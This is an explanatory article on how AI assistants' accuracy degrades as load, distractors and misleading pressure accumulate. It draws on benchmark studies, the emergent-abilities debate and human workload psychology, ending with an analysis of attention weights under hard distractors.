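# Gradual and Abrupt Decline in AI Assistants as Pressures Accumulate

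## What gradual and abrupt decline mean

An AI assistant can answer a question correctly when it is asked alone and get the same question wrong when other material surrounds it. Researchers measure how much performance falls as material is added, and whether it falls gradually or abruptly. In a gradual decline, performance drops a little with each addition. In an abrupt decline, it holds steady through many additions and then fails within a few more.

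Suppose a property manager asks an assistant for the last date on which a tenant can give notice, and attaches the lease, where clause 14 sets the date at 31 March. The manager then adds the leases of eleven other tenants and a year of emails about the car park, and also asks the assistant to convert every rent in the file to euros. In one of the emails, a colleague says that notice is due by 30 June. When the assistant answers 31 March, the manager replies twice that the date is in June. The correct answer is 31 March throughout, because clause 14 has not changed.

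Such an assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and here it has to hold the leases, the emails and the conversation so far. Many recent models also write out intermediate working before they reply, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much they write. Researchers usually measure a model's performance by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and reporting its accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right.

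### Load and pressure

Load is anything that makes a task more demanding without changing its correct answer, such as the extra leases and the currency conversion. Pressure is anything that pushes a model towards a particular wrong answer or action, such as the manager's insistence on June. The colleague's remark is a misleading cue, which is information in the prompt that points towards a wrong answer. It also counts as pressure, even though the colleague is not part of the conversation. Load and pressure tend to cause different errors. Under load, the assistant might give any of a dozen wrong dates or skip the question, while most of its wrong answers under pressure would probably be 30 June.

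A distractor is material that the answer does not need. Distractors that resemble the needed material are hard (another tenant's notice clause, for example), and those that do not are easy (the car park emails, for example).

A degradation curve plots performance against load or pressure, which must be measured in something countable, such as tokens, distractors, instructions, or the number of times a user repeats a claim.

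### Four shapes of decline

In a steady decline, performance falls by about the same amount with each equal increase in load. If that amount is small, the decline is called graceful degradation, a phrase that Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow applied to human performance in the 1970s. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of long inputs, found a nearly steady decline in most of its 26 models between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, with length on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same distance. On an ordinary axis, the same results would look much steeper at the start, because the first doubling adds 8,000 tokens and the last adds 64,000, for roughly the same loss.

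That steeper start is a front-loaded decline, in which the first small dose causes most of the loss and further doses add little. Exponential decay has this form because each addition removes a fixed fraction of the remaining performance. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with 10 to 500 simultaneous instructions in which GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. A tester who starts at a moderate load can miss a front-loaded decline because most of the loss has already happened.

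An abrupt breakdown is a plateau followed by a steep fall. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports one for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards answers that are both accurate and complete, stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 until the input filled 40% of the maximum context. By 50% it had dropped to 0.30, and it did not recover at greater lengths. In *ATLAS*, some models kept declining gradually after 128,000 tokens, while others dropped sharply. A summary that compares only a short setting with a long one doesn't show whether the decline between them was gradual or abrupt.

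Performance can also rise before it falls. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) tested models that answer questions from passages supplied by a search system, and accuracy first improved and then declined as the number of passages grew. A plausible reason is that each added passage makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but the distractors that come with it eventually outweigh that gain. *StressPrompt* (2024) found a similar pattern when it varied how stressful the prompt's wording was, with the best performance at moderate stress.

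### The logistic curve

Researchers often describe a plateau and fall with the logistic curve, an S-shaped line with two parameters:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − m)))

Here x is the load, P(x) is the probability of a correct answer, and the midpoint m is the load at which that probability has fallen to one half. The slope s determines how fast it falls. Near the midpoint, each extra unit of load lowers the probability by about s/4, and the drop from 90% to 10% takes about 4.4/s units. The same increase in load therefore lowers the probability by different amounts depending on the starting load, which matters when several pressures act together.

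Suppose two models both have their midpoint at 50 distractors. With a slope of 0.05, success falls from 90% at 6 distractors to 10% at 94. With a slope of 0.5, it falls from 90% at about 46 to 10% at about 54. The steep model stays above 95% up to 44 distractors, while the shallow one is below 95% even with none. If a report gave only the midpoint, the two models would look equal.

Whether either curve counts as abrupt depends on the loads that occur in use. If an office's requests contain 0 to 100 distractors, the shallow curve is a gradual decline across the whole range. If the range extends into the thousands, the same decline takes up a small part of it and looks abrupt. If requests never contain more than 10, success on the shallow curve falls only from 92% to 88%, while the steep model seems perfect because its drop at 50 is never reached.

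For practical purposes, the load a model can handle at a high success rate is often more useful than the midpoint. Kutomanov measured this with rules that each replace one word with another, and found that GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. Such figures go out of date quickly. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the software vendor Arize reran a 2025 benchmark in 2026 and found a roughly tenfold improvement in about a year.

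A logistic (S-shaped) curve can fit a shallow decline as well as a steep one, so a good fit alone is not evidence of a breakdown. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions at once and compared linear, exponential and logistic fits. The logistic curve fit best for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, but only GPT-5-mini declined steeply. Between 5 and 16 instructions, the share it followed fell from 85% to 26%, while Sonnet's fell from 83% to 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined from the start with no plateau, and on coding tasks the curves were closer to straight lines, so the shape of the decline depends on both the model and the task.

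The logistic curve is also least trustworthy for easy tasks, where users most want to rely on it. Hamilton (2026) objects that fitting the curve around its midpoint forces the predicted error rate on easy tasks towards zero, although real systems keep some background rate of random error. Research on AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions, shows how large the problem can be. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two curves for how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Both fit the same data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time differed by a factor of 20.

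### How scoring can create a steep fall

The curves so far assume a single way of scoring performance. But many tasks consist of steps, and a benchmark may give credit only when every step is right. If a task needs 50 correct steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of complete success is p^50. That is about 61% when each step is 99% reliable, 36% at 98%, and 8% at 95%. A four-point drop in reliability per step, from 99% to 95%, therefore lowers the chance of complete success by 53 points.

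This can turn a mild change into an apparent collapse. Suppose each added unit of load doubles the error rate per step, starting from one error in a thousand:

| Added load | Reliability per step | All 50 steps correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 67% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 45% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 20% |
| 6 | 93.6% | 4% |

On a chart from 0 to 100%, the middle column would decline only slightly, while the right-hand column would fall from near-certain success to near-certain failure.

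Lengthening the task while per-step accuracy p stays fixed, by contrast, makes success decline exponentially, with the largest losses first and no plateau. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of finishing drops below one half at 69 steps if per-step accuracy is 99%, and at 693 steps if it is 99.9%.

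Both calculations assume that errors are independent, the error rate is constant and mistakes are never repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between errors can make the true figure much higher or lower.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of the formula being too pessimistic. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to other software. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step of a chain. The rest probably arises because a model that copes with the early parts of a given chain tends to cope with the later parts as well.

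Errors also cluster within a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs, most of them with a label on every step. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates held throughout, just under 5% of steps would be wrong on average. A 50-step run would be flawless about 9% of the time if errors were independent, but about 22% of the time at the two measured rates, because errors would be concentrated in runs that had already gone wrong. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

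In other settings the formula is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate later turns became, even in very large models. Models that worked through each turn before answering did not show the effect. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate on long tasks, but he abandoned the idea after Hamilton's analysis showed the rate falling as a task goes on.

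*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model, but that real outcomes are often bimodal, with runs either going well or derailing badly. If each run breaks suddenly but at a different load, the average over many runs will decline smoothly. Pooling results can therefore hide abrupt breakdowns, while all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual decline look abrupt.

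### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about scoring became prominent in a debate over model size. Several research groups had reported emergent abilities, skills such as multi-digit arithmetic that seemed absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right, and a smooth improvement in p looks like a leap. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on multiplication and addition by the number of wrong tokens, the leap became a gradual rise. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.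 One was exact match, and the other gave full marks when the right option was the model's most probable choice. Their derivation assumes that tokens are independent. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true, but the approximation reproduced the general pattern.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the jump remained. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that partial credit can mislead too. A model that answers 2724 for the sum of 4237 and 5487 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments that trained the same model many times from different random starting points.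 The results fell into separate groups of successes and failures, which remained separate under a continuous score. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

This debate concerns abilities that appear as models grow, and its experiments do not settle what happens when load increases on a finished model. But the same arithmetic applies. If a report of sudden collapse under load relies on exact match alone, the model itself may have declined gradually.

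That may not matter to the person relying on the answer. If a property manager needs 50 rents converted for a payment run and 49 are correct, one tenant pays the wrong amount, and a score of 98% understates the problem. Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about repeated attempts. Their 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any of five tries worked, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to work. They consider the stricter count the relevant one for agents whose actions have lasting effects, because such agents cannot simply try again.

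The underlying curve still matters for predicting a collapse. In the table above, errors per step double with each unit of load, so a tester who tracked them could predict the collapse while complete success was still at 90%. If reliability per step instead holds steady and then drops abruptly, measurements at low load show no such trend, and the tester has to measure at higher loads to find the drop.

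## How people perform as workload rises

Psychologists studied how people cope with rising workload for decades before language models existed. Much of that work explains how performance can hold steady while a task gets harder. The usual explanation is that people with spare attentional capacity can absorb extra work without making more mistakes, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much capacity they have left. Researchers disagree about what happens when it runs out, and about why even two easy tasks interfere with each other.

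### Effort and its limits

In their 1975 paper *On Data-Limited and Resource-Limited Processes*, Norman and Bobrow compared the mind to a computer whose programs compete for limited processing effort, memory and communication channels, which they called resources. Their performance-resource function plots how well a person does a task against the amount of resources the task receives.

A clerk might copy reference numbers from a smudged photocopy while talking on the phone. On a graph of the clerk's performance, the horizontal axis is the share of attention given to copying, and the vertical axis is the share of numbers copied correctly. In this example, with invented figures, the clerk copies nothing below 10% attention. At 10%, the curve jumps to 32% correct, then rises one point for each extra point of attention until it reaches 92% correct at 70% attention. More attention doesn't help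 after that, because smudges make the remaining 8% of the numbers unreadable.

Copying is resource-limited on the slope, where more effort produces more correct numbers, and data-limited on the flat part, where extra effort doesn't help but a cleaner photocopy would raise the maximum number correct. Norman and Bobrow argued that most processes have both regions. Their idealised curve, which Smith (2003) describes point by point in *Resource Allocation Theory*, has a second flat stretch partway up, where performance stays level until resources reach another minimum and then climbs again.

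The clerk's curve, read from right to left, shows what happens as the phone call takes up more attention. Losing the first 30 points of attention doesn't affect accuracy, and each of the next 60 points lost lowers accuracy by one point. Any further loss stops the copying altogether. One task can therefore have a plateau, a gradual decline and an abrupt breakdown.

Norman and Bobrow expected overloaded people to usually show graceful degradation. They supposed this happens because mental processes make rough results available before they finish. For example, someone who half hears a sentence can often guess what it meant. A process that produced nothing until its last step would instead fail abruptly when resources ran short.

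### Spare capacity and the red line

Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, turned these ideas into equations borrowed from economics. They compared a person to a farmer who divides land, labour and fertiliser between crops. Performance P depends on the resources R that a task receives and on everything else about the task and the person, such as the quality of the material and the amount of practice. They called these other factors subject-task parameters (STP):

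P = f(STP, R)

The demand D is the amount of resources needed to reach an intended level of performance P′:

D = d(STP, P′)

The supply S meets the demand until it reaches the total available, R_L:

S = min(D, R_L)

Suppose a person has 100 units available for a task that demands 60, and each increase in load raises the demand by 10. Supply keeps up through the first four increases, so performance stays at the intended level. The fifth raises demand to 110, but supply stops at 100, and performance drops below the target. The equations predict the plateau and where it ends, but the size of the drop depends on f. A shortage of 10 units may lower performance only slightly if the task yields partial results, but a task that needs at least 105 units to work at all fails completely.

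In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens calls the region where capacity exceeds demand residual capacity. The region where demand exceeds capacity is overload, and the red line is the boundary between them. A driver who keeps speeding up along a winding road uses more and more attention, but lane keeping only begins to fail past the red line. Wickens considers residual capacity the ideal state because it leaves some capacity for unexpected events.

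Locating the red line is harder than defining it. According to Wickens, the lack of a single scale of demand on which to place it is an unsolved problem. *State of science* (2015), a review of workload research, still listed measuring red lines among the field's challenges. Navon and Gopher had already suspected that no single measure was possible, because different tasks draw on different mental mechanisms. The 2022 overview by Longo, Wickens and colleagues likewise treats workload as having several dimensions.

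Researchers can still detect shrinking spare capacity with the secondary-task method. They first measure how well people do a second task alone, then add it to the main task, usually with instructions to put the main task first. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Psychological Aspects* explains that the less performance on the second task drops, the less capacity the main task must be using. In the numerical example, a main task that demands 60 units leaves 40 for the second task, and one that demands 80 leaves 20. People do the main task equally well in both cases, but they should do worse on the second task when the main task demands 80.

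A fuller version asks people to divide their effort between the tasks in different proportions. The researcher then plots performance on one task against performance on the other, producing a curve called a performance operating characteristic. If the two tasks compete for all of a person's capacity, any improvement on one worsens performance on the other. *The Dynamics of Capacity Allocation in Single and Dual Task Performance* found a flat stretch on such a curve and interpreted it as unused capacity.

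That interpretation depends on resource theory being right. Navon later criticised the theory in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?*, which argues that many effects attributed to limited resources are just as likely without them. The paper finds severe constraints on three of the standard tests, mostly because of circularity. A researcher who takes interference as evidence of a shared resource can't then use that resource to explain the interference. A falling score on a second task is therefore a useful warning but weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

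### How people protect the main task

People also make an effort to stay on the plateau. The psychologist Robert Hockey argued in 1997 that someone under stress or high load can protect the main task by trying harder, which causes strain, or can settle for a lower standard. He called this compensatory control. Other things tend to suffer before the main task does. People neglect less important duties, fall back on simpler methods, show more physical signs of strain, and carry their tiredness into whatever they do next. Performance on the main task may therefore hold steady even as the risk of failure grows.

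Air traffic controllers provide the best-known example of a change in method. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, proposed that some procedures require less effort from a given controller than others, and that controllers use these procedures more as traffic grows. They also relax some of the quality standards they set for themselves. For example, a controller might work out a short route for each aircraft when handling two, but line them up along one standard route when handling ten. In Navon and Gopher's terms, the controller has lowered the intended performance P′ and with it the demand D. Sperandio concluded that controllers make these adjustments as load rises to avoid the abrupt onset of overload, and that the changes in procedure can serve as an indirect measure of load.

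Such a change can hide a decline from anyone who measures only one thing. In the example, the number of safe landings would stay flat, while the standard route would increase delay or fuel use. It is also hard to choose the horizontal axis of a degradation curve. Büsing, who studied how controllers simplify traffic, points out that one more aircraft may or may not make the job harder, depending on where it is and what the others are doing. Ten aircraft in a line may be easier to handle than five on crossing paths. A curve drawn against the number of aircraft could therefore have a flat stretch even if the controller had no spare capacity.

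Changing methods delays overload but doesn't rule it out. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) cites considerable evidence that people under high workload are prone to errors or breakdowns.

### Why two tasks interfere

Dual-task interference is the drop in performance on one task caused by doing another at the same time. It occurs even when both tasks are trivial. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments on this effect. In a typical one, a person hears a tone and, a fraction of a second later, sees a shape. They press one of two keys according to the tone's pitch and name the shape. As the gap between the tone and the shape gets shorter, the person takes longer to name the shape, while the time they take to press the key often hardly changes. When the gap is already short, each millisecond cut from it can add nearly a millisecond to the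 time taken to name the shape.

Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period. It persists when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, and when one response is by hand and the other by voice or foot, so competition for the same eyes or fingers cannot explain it. Surprise about the timing cannot explain it either. In choice tasks, people respond slowly to the second signal even when the gap between signals is the same on every trial, but they slow very little if the first signal needs no response.

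Pashler concluded that the mind can choose a response for only one task at a time, which makes this step a bottleneck. The same applies to retrieving something from memory. Recognising a familiar shape and carrying out a movement can mostly overlap with work on another task.

Suppose the tone sounds at time zero and the person finishes choosing the first response at 300 milliseconds. The shape appears at 50 milliseconds and takes 100 to recognise, so the person recognises it at 150 but can't start choosing the second response until 300. If the experimenter dims the shape and recognition takes 100 milliseconds longer, it finishes at 250, and the second response is no later than before. If recognition takes 200 milliseconds longer, it finishes at 350, and the second response is 50 milliseconds later. With a bottleneck, extra load can therefore leave response times unchanged up to a point, even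 though the person has no spare capacity for choosing responses.

Several experiments confirmed that dimming the second signal costs less when the gap is short. Others located the bottleneck by slowing down different stages:

- Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with either one keypress or a sequence of three. In one experiment the sequence took about 489 milliseconds longer to complete, but it delayed the second response by only 64. Making the movements therefore held up the other task very little.
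- McCann and Johnston made the second choice harder by scrambling which key went with which size of shape. This added about 60 milliseconds whatever the gap, as it should if choosing has to wait its turn.
- In another of Pashler's experiments, people looked for a green T among green Os and red Ts while responding to a tone. They were almost as accurate when the tasks overlapped as when a long gap separated them.

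These results are strong evidence for a bottleneck, but Pashler limits this conclusion to people with modest practice. After several sessions of training, some people can combine two simple choice tasks with almost no delay. Pashler also accepts that a bottleneck can be a strategy, as when people do two tasks in turn to avoid confusion.

A bottleneck delays responses without necessarily making them wrong, but the delays can grow quickly as load rises. Suppose choices arrive at random and occupy the bottleneck for a variable time that averages b. If it is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of bρ/(1 − ρ). With b at 0.2 seconds, the wait is 0.2 seconds when the bottleneck is busy half the time, 1.8 seconds at 90% and 3.8 seconds at 95%. If each response is due within two seconds, a small increase in load near the limit can make a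 system that is usually on time usually late, even though every answer might still be right.

Capacity sharing gives a different account. On this view people work on several tasks at once and each task gets less of a common supply. Performance then falls by degrees, and people can choose which task to favour. Drivers who talk less when traffic gets heavy seem to be doing just that. Wickens's multiple-resource theory adds that there are several supplies rather than one. Tasks interfere less when they differ in any of these respects:

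- whether they involve perceiving and thinking or choosing and carrying out an action
- whether the material is verbal or spatial
- whether it arrives by ear or by eye
- whether they need sharp central vision or the wider field of view that helps a driver stay in lane

A simple version of the theory gives each of two tasks a demand score of 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. Predicted interference is the sum of these two scores and a conflict score from 0 to 4, the number of these four dimensions the tasks share, so it ranges from 0 to 8. Reading directions aloud to a driver instead of showing them on a screen would reduce the conflict score without changing the demand scores.

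Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of the model in a driving simulator. Participants drove on roads of three difficulty levels while doing a second task, which they either heard, saw at head height or saw lower down. Across the nine conditions, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variation in the second task. With only nine conditions, these percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because this version left out the distinction between central and peripheral vision, and partly because drivers treated lane keeping as the main task and protected it. Measuring lane keeping alone would therefore have missed much of the interference between the tasks.

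The theories also allow for cross talk, in which the content of one task disturbs the other. Wickens gives the example of two tasks that both use digits. The accounts overlap, and Wickens regards the bottleneck as a special case of multiple resources in which the supply for choosing responses is very small. They still lead to different expectations when someone takes on more tasks:

| Account | Expected effect of adding tasks | What should reduce it |
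| --- | --- | --- |
| Single bottleneck | Later responses wait longer, and may miss a deadline | Spacing the tasks out |
| One shared capacity | All tasks that share the supply get worse by degrees once spare capacity is gone | Making any of the tasks easier |
| Multiple resources | Tasks that draw on the same supply suffer most | Moving a task to a different sense or type of material |
| Cross talk | Tasks with similar content get mixed up | Making the content less alike |

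### The case for sudden failure

In 1987 the sport psychologists Lew Hardy and John Fazey proposed a theory that, unlike those above, requires performance to collapse. In their view, an athlete who is both worried and physically worked up can fail suddenly, and calming down slightly afterwards will not restore the performance. They objected to the common belief that athletes improve up to a moderate level of arousal and then gradually decline.

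They used the cusp catastrophe, a surface from a branch of mathematics that studies how smooth changes in causes can produce jumps in effects. Its simplest form can be written with performance y, a factor x that pushes performance down, and a factor b that determines whether the change is smooth:

y³ − by + x = 0

The variables x, y and b are all on arbitrary scales with zero in the middle. When b is negative, each value of x gives exactly one level of performance, y, which declines smoothly as x rises. When b is positive, some values of x allow two stable levels of performance, and which one occurs depends on what happened before.

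With b = 3, for example, performance (y) declines gradually from a high level until x reaches 2. At that point y is 1, and any further increase in x makes y drop to about −2. If x then decreases, performance stays low until x falls below −2, when it returns to the upper level. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In Hardy and Fazey's model, b corresponds to cognitive anxiety, which is worry about how one will do, and x to physiological arousal, such as a racing heart. In their full model, moderate arousal can also improve performance before the drop.

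Unlike an S-shaped curve, however steep, this model predicts hysteresis, meaning that performance at a given load depends on whether the load has been rising or falling. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to raise the load and then lower it again.

Hardy and Gaynor Parfitt tested the model in a 1991 experiment with eight experienced female basketball players. The players took shots when their anxiety about a match was high and again when it was low. In both conditions, the experimenters used exercise to vary the players' heart rates and tested them as arousal rose and as it fell. When anxiety was high, performance followed a different curve on the way up than on the way down, as the model predicts. When anxiety was low, the two curves matched. Under high anxiety, the players' best performances were better, their worst were worse, and their largest drops were bigger.

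The overlap under low anxiety suggests that tiredness alone does not explain the gap under high anxiety, since tiredness should have separated the curves in both conditions. But the experiment had only eight players, and the experimenters had to fit curves to each player's scores. A heart rate raised by running is also not the same as one raised by fear. The gap between the rising and falling curves shows that performance depends on what came before, but not that it jumps from one stable level to another, since a slow recovery after a bad spell would also produce a gap. When Cohen, Pargman and Tenenbaum tested the model on dart throwing in 2003, they did not find the predicted hysteresis. The basketball experiment gives researchers a reason to test for hysteresis but does not prove a general law.

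### The Yerkes-Dodson curve

The belief that Hardy and Fazey attacked is usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law. Textbooks draw it as an upside-down U, with performance highest at moderate arousal and lower on either side. The name comes from a 1908 paper by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who did not measure arousal or study performance under stress.

They trained mice to enter a white box rather than a black one. A mouse that chose the black box got an electric shock, and they recorded how many trials each mouse needed before it chose correctly every time. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. At medium difficulty, the mice learned fastest with a medium shock. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, a fairly weak shock worked best. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster as the shock got stronger,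 throughout the range tested.

The experiment tested only a handful of mice at each shock strength and found that the best strength for learning depended on how hard the discrimination task was. Later psychologists replaced shock strength with arousal, motivation or anxiety, and speed of learning with performance in general. They often left out the easy condition, which did not produce an upside-down U.

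The curve also explains little unless researchers measure arousal separately, because almost any result fits it. They can attribute good performance to moderate arousal and poor performance to too little or too much. *StressPrompt* found the same shape in models, which did best with moderately stressful wording, but the mouse experiments provide no evidence about why.

### What a language model could share with people

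Four ideas from this research lead to predictions that a tester can check on a model without assuming it has anything like a human mind.

If spare capacity keeps performance steady as load rises, performance on a second task should decline before performance on the main one. As a lease file grows, for example, a model might begin to make mistakes in a currency conversion while still answering every question about the lease correctly. For a model that writes out its working, the number of tokens it writes is a rough measure of effort. Longer working with flat accuracy as load rises resembles Hockey's extra effort. Under Navon and Gopher's equation S = min(D, R_L), a tighter cap on the amount of working should make this plateau in accuracy end at a lower load. If the plateau ends at the same load whatever the cap, the amount of working does not sustain it.

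Researchers can test for a bottleneck by changing how two tasks are arranged while keeping their content the same. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so it must deliver the results in some order, but it may not work them out in that order. If asking for the same two results in separate replies removes most of the loss, then having to produce them together was the problem. If the loss depends instead on how similar the tasks are, cross talk is more likely. Human reaction-time experiments do not transfer directly, because a model's response time depends on the hardware and on how much it writes.

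Like Sperandio's controllers, a model might change its method before its score falls. It might calculate each of the first ten rents and estimate the rest, or check every clause in a short file but only the headings in a long one. A tester can look for such changes in the output and in the log of files the model opened. The model's own description of how it worked is weaker evidence, because it may not match how the model produced the answer.

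Testing for hysteresis requires the most care. If a model has no memory between conversations, a breakdown in one cannot carry over to the next. Within a conversation, earlier distractors remain in the prompt, so the load does not fall when the user stops adding to it. The tester has to delete the distractors but keep the model's earlier answers, then compare its accuracy with that in a new conversation at the same load. Lower accuracy in the old conversation would show dependence on history. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, planted wrong answers made later turns less accurate, which suggests one way this could happen.

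Explanations that depend on a body are much harder to apply to AI assistants. The after-effects Hockey describes involve tiredness, and the cusp model requires physiological arousal. An assistant may get worse over a long conversation, but a fresh copy given the same text would probably do just as badly, which suggests that the cause is the text rather than fatigue. Although an assistant has no physiological arousal, stressful wording can still change its answers.

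Time pressure is a similar case. A 30-second deadline gives a person less time to think, but stating that deadline in a prompt doesn't reduce a model's computation unless the model responds by writing less reasoning. A tester can separate the effect of the stated deadline from the effect of less reasoning by giving the model the same deadline with a fixed amount of reasoning, then cutting the reasoning without mentioning a deadline.

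## Misleading documents in a long context

Assistants often answer questions from documents that a search system finds. The system looks for passages that resemble the question, so it also returns hard distractors, such as the other tenants' notice clauses in the property manager's case. Researchers have measured how accuracy changes as the number of hard distractors rises.

Early tests tried only a few different numbers of distractors. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) hid a sentence containing the answer in texts of increasing length and tested 18 models with zero, one or four distractors. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Three data points are too few to show much about the shape of the decline.

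### The First Drop of Ink experiment

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) raised the share of hard distractors in small steps while keeping the context length fixed. Each prompt had a question, a passage with the answer, and enough distractors to fill between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each distractor was 100 to 150 tokens long, so the longest prompts held roughly 1,000 of them. The questions came from the public datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly ask for a single fact, and HotpotQA, which requires combining several.

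The researchers found hard distractors by searching Wikipedia for passages on the question's topic, and used GPT-4o mini to discard any that contained the answer. They filled the rest of the context with either easy distractors, which repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, or random Wikipedia passages. They tested 12 proportions of hard distractors, from 0% to 100%, with 200 questions in each setting. The four models, all open-weight, were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B.

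GPT-4o mini also graded the answers, because simple text matching had rejected 36 correct answers out of 200 on HotpotQA. The researchers checked 100 answers from each question set by hand and found 17 correct ones that GPT-4o mini had marked wrong.

Most of the loss came early. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B answered Natural Questions from a 128,000-token context, with easy distractors making up the remainder. Its accuracy fell from 87% with no hard distractors to 72.5% at a hard share of 10%, and to 62% at 100%. Gao and colleagues summarise such results with a drop ratio:

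drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

A straight-line decline would give 0.1, and this decline gives 14.5/25, or 0.58. The paper's text attributes the 0.58 to Qwen2.5-7B, but in its detailed results that model falls from 68% to 45.5% and then 32.5%, which gives 22.5/35.5, or 0.63.

The pattern has exceptions. On PopQA at the same length, Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 98% to 94% and then 80%, a ratio of 0.22, so most of its loss came later. In several 4,000-token contexts, accuracy hardly changed over the first 10%. The ratio is also misleading when the total loss is close to zero. With random passages at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B went from 29.5% to 34.5% and then 31.5% on PopQA. The resulting ratio of 2.5 looks like extreme front-loading, even though accuracy rose. With 200 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points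 either way, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

The shape of the decline also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In the longest contexts, a hard share of 10% already means about 100 hard distractors. On a logarithmic axis, Llama-3.1-8B's decline on Natural Questions looks fairly even, because each doubling of the hard share between 1% and 80% lowered its score by about 2 to 5 points.

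The number of hard distractors may also matter more than their share. About 30 of them fill a 4,000-token context, where they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by 6.5 points. In a 128,000-token context, the same number makes up only 3% of the distractors, but it lowered the score by 9 points. The losses at the two lengths were within two points of each other on TriviaQA and PopQA, but on HotpotQA the model lost 19.5 points at the shorter length and 12.5 at the longer one.

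### Why the first few can do the most damage

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the result. The weights add up to one, so a passage can gain weight only if other text loses it. The model computes the weights from scores called logits. A token's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so a small difference in logits makes a large difference in weight.

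Gao and colleagues define a distractor's margin as the answer passage's logit minus the distractor's. Easy distractors have a large margin, Δe, and hard ones a small margin, Δh. The total weight on the answer passage is then

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

- p is the share of distractors that are hard.
- a is the combined pull of the distractors if all of them were easy. It equals their total length, in multiples of the answer passage's length, times e^(−Δe).
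- b is their combined pull if all of them were hard, with e^(−Δh) in place of e^(−Δe).
- c is the pull of all other text, such as the question and the instructions.

The 1 in the denominator is the pull of the answer passage itself. (The paper counts a and b in tokens, which changes their size but not the argument.)

When b exceeds a, each extra hard distractor adds the same amount to the denominator, D. This shrinks the fraction a lot when D is small and very little when D is large. The slope of the curve, −(b − a)/D², is negative, and the second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D³, is positive, so the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then leveling off.

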